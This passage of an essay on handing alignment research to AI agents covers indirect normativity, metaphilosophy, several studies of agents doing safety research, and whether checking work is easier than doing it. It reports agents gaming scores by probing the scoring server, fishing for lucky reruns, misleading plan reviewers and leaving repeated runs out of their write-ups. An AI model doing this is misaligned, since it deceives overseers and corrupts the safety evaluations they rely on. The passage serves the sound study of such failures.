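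This is a good reason to postpone questions that can wait. But the principal has to settle some philosophical questions before switching the AI on, including what it should defer to. Bostrom considers building an AI to do whatever is morally right, using its superior intelligence to work out what that is. People then wouldn't have to define an idealised wish, but morality might require something they would hate, or there might be no moral facts for the AI to find. A compromise is for the AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as doing so is morally permissible. Someone still has to choose among these options, and a superintelligence that defers to the wrong thing might not let people choose again.

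### A goal that a computer could read

Yudkowsky called his definition poetic. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write one precisely enough for a machine.

His definition begins with a record of how one person responds to many different inputs. It then considers every computer program that would have produced the same responses, and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that is *L* bits long gets a weight proportional to

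2^(−*L*),

so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The result is a mathematical model of the person. The definition then puts this model into an imagined environment, with powerful computers and centuries in which to think about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally decides on.

Nobody could run this calculation, but an AI might be able to reason about its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). Nobody can count those primes, but the prime number theorem says that about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime, and this estimate is extremely accurate. There is no such theorem about what a person would conclude after centuries of thought, so the AI would have to rely on much rougher evidence, such as what people say and do now.

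Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think the definition solved the problem of controlling AI, and said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

Some readers welcomed the proposal as a way forward on Friendly AI. Another thought it was a strange detour, like fixing global warming by building a city on the Moon whose inhabitants would work on the problem. That reader thought people might as well try to solve it themselves. Someone replied that nobody has to build the city, because the AI only needs to predict what its inhabitants would decide. But the AI might still seize enormous resources to make its prediction more accurate.

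Christiano later extended the idea to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. An AI that wants good outcomes would normally choose the action *a* with the highest value of

𝔼[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)],

where *U*(*w*) is how good the principal would judge a possible world *w* to be after ideal reflection. But philosophers disagree about what it means to expect an outcome given an action. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano avoids the question by defining *U*′(*a*) as how good the principal would judge the action itself to be after ideal reflection. The AI then chooses the action with the highest value of

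𝔼[*U*′(*a*)].

Such an AI can act sensibly before anyone has settled the philosophical questions. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the principal would rate a bold plan +10 and a 10% chance that they would rate it −200. The expected rating is 9 − 20 = −11, so the AI would prefer a cautious plan that it is sure the principal would rate +5.

The imagined reflection only needs to predict consequences as well as the AI does, because the AI cannot act on consequences it does not foresee. Christiano's main doubt is whether real AI systems will work by rating each possible action. If designers have to organise an AI around a particular theory of choice, they may have to understand that theory themselves.

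### What stays with the principal

Each of these proposals leaves a great deal of moral philosophy to the delegate, but requires the principal to make some decisions first.

| Decision | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | Everyone now alive | Open, including whether to follow wishes or moral truth | One person |
| How to idealise them | Which improvements to imagine, and in what order | Open, depending on the standard chosen | What environment and tools to give the person |
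| When to stop | When to make the AI's start irrevocable | When to stop revising the standard | When the person gives an answer |

Yudkowsky would base the AI on everyone's values so that its programmers have no more say than anybody else. To test this, he imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They would not accept an AI based on his values, and he would not accept one based on theirs, but both might agree to one based on the whole world's.

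Even this rule leaves hard cases. A six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes alone might turn it into something no longer human. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole decide such cases. But if 80% of people remained selfish even after idealisation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He accepted this risk because a rule against it would let the programmers overrule humanity, though he admitted that the programmers would also be the ones choosing to let humanity decide.

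Idealisation has a circularity problem, because the AI cannot work out what people would want if they were wiser without some idea of what "wiser" means. Yudkowsky's answer is to start with improvements that are easier to define, such as knowing more, and then let each improved self choose the next standard. He thought different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, each satisfactory by its own standard.

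Critics of indirect normativity can also describe in advance how ideal reflection might go wrong. Spending centuries alone could distort a person's thinking, and social pressure could lead a group to an answer that its members would once have rejected. If these outcomes would be failures, there must be some standard for judging them other than the result of the reflection, so the result cannot simply define what people value.

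Deciding when to stop is hard partly because a good result may look terrible to us now. Yudkowsky argues that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. He suggests that the programmers might need a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers could try another definition, but not many, because having more definitions to choose from gives them more influence over the future. Choosing freely among three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, and choosing among 16 gives them four.

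Reflection on values may also have no natural stopping point. A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* pointed out that no society has ever arrived at a final set of values. If values are partly an adaptation to circumstances, they will keep changing as circumstances do, and the principal would have to decide when to stop without any sign that reflection had finished.

### Judging the delegate's philosophy

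The principal also has to decide whether the delegate is good at philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about this for many years, worries that nobody knows how to tell. Philosophers of science can explain fairly well why experiments and criticism lead scientists towards better theories, but Dai thinks people understand much less about what philosophers are doing when they reason well. He calls this subject metaphilosophy.

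Dai distinguishes two ways to build an AI that does philosophy. Its designers could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as a method. Or the AI could rely on the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding how those minds work, as Christiano's definition does. The second way is possible sooner, but the AI inherits any flaws in the philosophers' thinking.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the difficulty. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only the closed box can expect

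$1,000,000 × *p*,

and people who take both can expect

$1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*).

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average, while taking both yields $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gives $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

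Dai regards the popularity of taking both boxes as a sign that people often cannot recognise good philosophy, but philosophers who favour both boxes could say that Dai is the one failing to recognise it. No experiment would settle the dispute, because both sides agree about who would end up richer and disagree about whether that makes the choice rational. If an AI announced the correct answer, about as many philosophers might still reject it.

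The worry also applies to language models that have learned philosophy from human writing. Such a model is trained on the work of both good and bad philosophers, and a user has to decide which ones it should imitate. Even a correct theory of metaphilosophy might not help if most people could not recognize it as correct.

Some people find the problem less serious. A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that the concept is hopelessly broad, because people reach metaphilosophy by thinking hard enough about almost anything. Others doubt that every philosophical disagreement has a right answer. Sometimes people may have to choose between ways of reasoning, and a delegate could set out the options without deciding for them. And if philosophy is mainly about clarifying language, as Ludwig Wittgenstein thought, language models may already be making good progress toward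 doing it well.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers the possibility that superintelligence will be good at philosophy by default, because the thinking that makes it superintelligent would also help it answer philosophical questions. One writer who finds Dai's arguments compelling put the chance of this at 30 to 40%, assuming the AI does what its makers intend. By "good at philosophy", the writer meant only that the AI would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy.

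Forethought also proposes what it calls an escalating ladder, in which philosophers would evaluate AI systems' philosophical ability and so produce systems that are better at philosophy than people are now. The first evaluators would have to be human, and the project's organisers would have to choose them. A panel that favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem might train a different AI philosopher from a panel that favoured taking one.

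## What AI researchers have achieved when given alignment problems

Researchers have so far given AI agents narrower problems than working out what humanity should want. The agents did best when a computer could score each attempt within hours, and worst when people had to read the work and judge its quality.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The agents' clearest success is on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a more capable model using only a less capable model's judgements. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The stronger model may learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes. In the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for training methods that prevent this copying.

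The teacher and the student were both small, freely available models, and the student was about eight times the size of the teacher. In the main task, a model had to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents had the teacher's guesses but not the correct answers. They measured their progress by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

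The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.23. A student with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

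The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two people, who only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The two people would also have put in only 112 hours between them if they worked eight hours a day for a week. But the difference in scores is very large, and another 800 agent-hours would cost only $18,000.

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used the fact that the order of the two answers should not matter. If a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when it reads A first, it should also give A 70% when it reads B first. After some ordinary training, the method made small random changes to the student and, without needing the correct answers, moved it in whichever direction made its predictions more confident and less dependent on the order.

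Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples where the teacher's guess fitted how the student already grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as alien, but they found most of the others simple and intuitive. Understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

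A method that works on one dataset may rely on some peculiarity of it, so the team tested two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and whether computer programs were. They adjusted the methods' settings but changed nothing else about them.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before any training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code.

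The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the same infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The method depends on the model clearly preferring one of two answers before training, and on this data its preferences were too weak to be useful. The team tested only this method and used a simple way of measuring preferences, so the result is little evidence about whether the other methods would have worked.

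### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. None of the authors had predicted these tricks.

On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. One agent also grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct.

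Agents could even extract correct answers from the server that scored their work. An agent would change its prediction for only one test example and submit again. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. If there are 1,000 test examples and a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005. The server reported even changes this small.

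Others trained the same model many times with different random numbers and kept the luckiest result. The team disqualified the entries it caught gaming the score. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 score partly reflects practice on the same material. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents had not developed it on that task.

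### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents a task closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models, one kind at a time.

Four agents began each project by surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not change its account to fit them. Once another AI had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. Agents could not use training data from a stronger model, because the model being trained might just have copied the stronger one's good behaviour.

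A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each one, it worked out how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.91 has closed 82% of the gap. The formula resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is perfect behaviour instead of the best the model could do with good supervision.

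The program combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

Chen and colleagues report large differences between the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

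| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
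| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harms others or acts covertly to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
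| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not been working towards. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods chosen from the top scorers also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team then used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving, and found improvements in almost every case. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The result therefore depended on people choosing several good measures, conceptual work that the agents did not do.

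The methods also seem to have made the model worse at following instructions, which the headline results don't show. The team rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following precise instructions, but the test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that the model is as capable as before.

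### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team also asked 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems. They had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

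The people, however, never saw how their ideas performed. The team implemented and scored each idea once, while the agents could learn from well over a hundred attempts on most problems. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Picking the best of many attempts also makes the agents look better than they are, because scores are partly luck. If 150 methods are equally good and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average.

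In the deception results, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on the comparison used. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which came from a researcher who had no chance to test anything.

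Price may matter more than who had the best idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Even if people would have outperformed the agents with a fair chance to iterate, a laboratory could get more from its budget by having agents try many ideas and people improve the most promising ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

### Do agents need ideas from people?

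If agents need people to tell them where to start, a shortage of researchers will also limit what the agents can do. The findings of the two Anthropic studies seem to conflict on whether agents need this help.

In April, each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result, compared with more than four times for agents that had them.

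In August, Chen and colleagues ran 30 projects that each started from one researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

One difference is that the April suggestions were vague and the August ideas were specific. In the preliminary work for the April study, agents did much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas sounded good but did not work, and agents that committed to one wasted time on it. Telling agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps also made them worse, because they stopped running quick, small tests before the more demanding ones.

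That does not explain why five different human ideas failed to help in August, since they should at least have led the agents to try different approaches. Perhaps variety was less useful because the literature already contained a good technique for most of the problems. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training a model to prefer some answers over others.

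In the August result, the agents didn't need an extra idea from an expert on top of the published research, but this doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. Every agent could read the survey of that research, most of which people wrote. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy project, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once.

The agents produced more original methods when the team required it. In two further runs, another AI rejected any method that was not novel enough. The AI judge rated the winning methods from these runs as more novel than the human ideas, and the methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

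### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an AI could train a model more capable than itself. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%.

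This is more impressive than the work on small models, because Opus 4.8 is a commercial product. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the audit score, whereas in the main experiments Petri was a useful check because nobody had used it to select methods. The released model also had to behave well in many situations that the audit does not cover, so a similar score does not mean the two versions were equally safe.

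The early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The team also did not test whether the improvement would last through the further training on other tasks that a company would normally do before release.

### Cheating in the August study

After the April study, the team knew to look for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). None of the methods that the team reported for the ten problems came from those 39 attempts.

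In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans, for instance by describing a forbidden method in general terms. Some cases fell into more than one category.

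The true rate may be higher, because the monitor could miss an agent that hid its intentions well. These agents often wrote down what they were doing and did not try hard to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that future models might not be as open.

### Choosing experiments well

The remaining tests cover AI research in general, and alignment is only a small part of them. They are still useful evidence because they measure skills that alignment research also needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

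They wrote eight new problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. To separate taste from programming skill, they had one AI write and run all the code. The model under test only decided what to try next, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. Each model and expert had one processor for up to 40 hours of computing.

The researchers measured taste by how little computing a model needed to match the best expert on each problem:

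compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, at the same score.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, at 2.3. This is a rough estimate because there were only eight problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

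The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final answers has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Quality is measured on a scale where 0 is a simple starting solution and 1 is the best expert's result. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching a good answer sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. It found that the models tuned, combined and sometimes modified known methods, but never invented a substantial new part. The experts did not invent one either. The problems may not have given anyone much reason to, since 40 hours is a short time and a good combination of known methods was enough to do well.

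The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a serious weakness in alignment research, where someone might release a model because a safety score seemed to have improved.

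The result most relevant to delegation comes from four problems on which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. They told the models that somebody would measure the final result, but not how. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models tried to build their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the final test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which was often a poor guide.

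Neither drop is statistically significant, because there were only four problems. The experts never tried the versions with hidden scores, and they might have done worse too. Still, one would expect this result if much of the models' success depends on other people supplying the measure. Somebody had also already chosen the problems, so the experiment does not show whether models can tell which ones are worth solving.

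### Matching a human discovery

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for one that would improve a model as much as a technique from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program learns only that it failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a technique that also uses the error message, which explains why the program failed, to give the model a much more detailed signal to learn from.

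Neither agent found anything comparable to the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown. The method also seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the repeated runs, and Sol's left them out. Each agent also described its method in detail without making clear that the method was unhelpful or mostly old. A researcher who relied on the write-ups would have thought both agents had succeeded.

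The comparison sets a high standard because Epoch AI picked a human project that had already succeeded. Many human teams that look for a better training technique also fail, and nobody gave another human team the same 3,000 hours. The test shows that the agents could not match one good paper, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

The agents had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models that had probably learned about the technique in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it without saying so and got the highest score of any agent. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result.

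### Papers that experts rejected

In the least structured test, agents had to write a whole research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was close to alignment. It concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other question was how to detect when a model for analysing tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and extra money for experiments.

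The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found its choice of experiments bizarre and hard to understand. The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help, and their first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had begun with. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

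The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to make its paper look better, in contrast to Epoch AI's findings. The difference may come from the task, since an agent writing a paper can report a negative result, while one that has to beat a score has nothing to show if it fails.

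Training a model to give harmful answers on one narrow subject can make it behave badly on others. In the work on personas, the agent also found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result that interested the reviewers.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. But the reviews were not close to recommending acceptance, and the team saw most of the same problems when it repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing ideas, and had little left for writing the paper.

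### What newer models may change

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both the August study and the study by Kirgis and colleagues. It reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour but could not write an acceptable paper, so the kind of task must explain much of the difference in results. The two studies also set different standards. A method that reduces sycophancy is useful even if it closely follows a published technique, but a conference would probably reject a paper that followed one so closely.

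Companies' use of agents fits this pattern. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks, but that the agents rarely did high-level planning. This is evidence of what researchers ask agents to do, which may be less than what agents could do.

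Some of these failures may be temporary. On Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, so Opus 5.5 needs little more than a third as much computing as Opus 4.8 to do equally well. Better models and software could also fix simple problems such as forgetting instructions or misjudging a deadline. Kirgis and colleagues found in trial runs that the papers were much worse when the model did not reason before acting. They could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research. If Epoch AI used the restricted version, its result for Fable 5 understates what the underlying model can do.

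The agents' failure to invent anything or abandon a bad approach may last longer, but two papers and one training technique are too little evidence to say that it will. The comparison with the 28 researchers could shift in favor of humans if someone lets people test and improve their ideas.

A more capable agent would not remove the limits of the measures. Some kinds of misbehaviour are too new or rare to have a benchmark, so an agent has no score to work towards. If people judge the work instead, they may miss errors, which is Bowkis and colleagues' concern about fuzzy tasks.

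Each repeat of the open-ended tests will also need new questions. Once a paper is public, later models may learn its answer in training, so a good result could come from memory. Epoch AI thinks GPT-6 Astra's result came mostly from memory.

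## Checking work one could not have done

Experts found out that the agents' papers were not good enough only by reading them. Delegation saves effort only if such reading is easier than doing the research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wrote that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research, and gave this as a reason to expect OpenAI's plan to work.

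Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but little time to check, and websites like Instagram, which take engineers years to build although anyone can quickly see whether they work. Leike gives an example closer to his plan in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People overlook many bugs in code, but if an AI points out a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

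The website example also shows a limit. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not that the site is leaking passwords.

### Quick to check, slow to solve

Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself. Anyone can confirm that it does by multiplying 83 by 97. Finding a factor by trying each prime number in turn would take 23 divisions, and the difference in effort becomes enormous for longer numbers. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be answered quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

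Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Lean, a proof assistant, only has to go through a finished proof once, while someone searching for the proof may take many wrong turns. Mathematicians could therefore accept a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody fully understood it.

The claim that a future AI is safe has a different form. It means roughly that

for every situation *x* the AI will meet, its behaviour in *x* is acceptable.

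No list of good cases can prove that an AI will behave acceptably in every situation, though a single bad case can disprove it. Someone who thinks an AI is unsafe may therefore be able to produce evidence that others can check quickly, while someone who thinks it is safe usually cannot. Proving safety is also hard because no one has an exact definition of "acceptable" and many of the situations do not exist yet.

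Some things are harder to check than to make. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that a principal does not have to judge every program, and can reject any unclear one and ask for another. In alignment, this would mean rejecting every proposal that people cannot follow, which is sensible but works only if some proposal they can follow is good enough.

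### Would good ideas ever win?

Readers of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argued about how much a principal can accomplish by checking work. One suggested that people who cannot yet check whether an AI is aligned may still be able to evaluate proposed methods for doing so. As a small demonstration, the reader described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge to ChatGPT, which suggested training the AI to explain its actions. The reader then asked how a misaligned system could defeat this, and ChatGPT answered that the system could give false explanations. The reader admitted that neither idea was new.

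Wentworth returned to the example of the client who wants seven perpendicular lines. If she cannot judge the drawing, he replied, she could hire someone else to judge it and try to assess that person's plan, but she would learn more by drawing a few lines herself. The reader answered that the client at least has a drawing to look at, whereas a bad alignment proposal can seem right to everyone.

A later reviewer thought Wentworth had neglected the main reason for hope, that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer did not believe the real world is like this.

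This is a convincing argument that checking is often easier, but it does not show that checking is easy enough. Scientists often take a long time to accept good ideas, and do so only after many experts have tested them. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without harm, while a company that believes a wrong safety argument might release a dangerous AI.

Training also changes which ideas the principal sees. In the discussion of *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a critic objected that rewarding an AI for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. Another participant thought it was very unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research.

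Suppose one proposal in 100 is right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted proposals will then be right. If training makes wrong proposals more persuasive, so that an equally careful reviewer accepts 30% of them, only about 3% of the accepted proposals will be right.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, consider what such errors could do to a whole programme of automated research. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. The programme's purpose is to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

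P(the next agent is not scheming | the evidence).

The estimated probability that the next agent is not scheming has to be high and calibrated before the company can release it. If a company gave many agents an estimate of 99%, about 99% of them should turn out not to be scheming. When the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's work.

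Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about a programme that fails to find a way to align the next agent but reports success than about one that reports its failure. A reported failure would be disappointing, but the company would know not to release the agent.

Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and whether the research as a whole has covered enough ground. People who train an agent on such tasks can only reward work that seems right to them, so the agent learns their errors along with their good judgement. The same people, or others with similar blind spots, then miss those errors again when they review the agent's work.

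In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the mistake, but in alignment the company may release the next agent before that happens. The company therefore needs agents that do these tasks well the first time.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks, and the same reviewers check their work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch.

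The first is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Current models already sometimes misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors easily, but this may change as tasks become harder to check.

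Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent testing whether a model schemes might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check the file name.

Human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read.

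The last two reasons concern the research as a whole. Copies of the same model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They also produce a lot of work. If 2% of papers contain a serious error that reviewers miss, an assessment based on ten papers has an 18% chance of including at least one such error, and an assessment based on 200 has a 98% chance. A larger collection may still be reliable with one bad paper in it, but only if its conclusions don't all depend on the same result.

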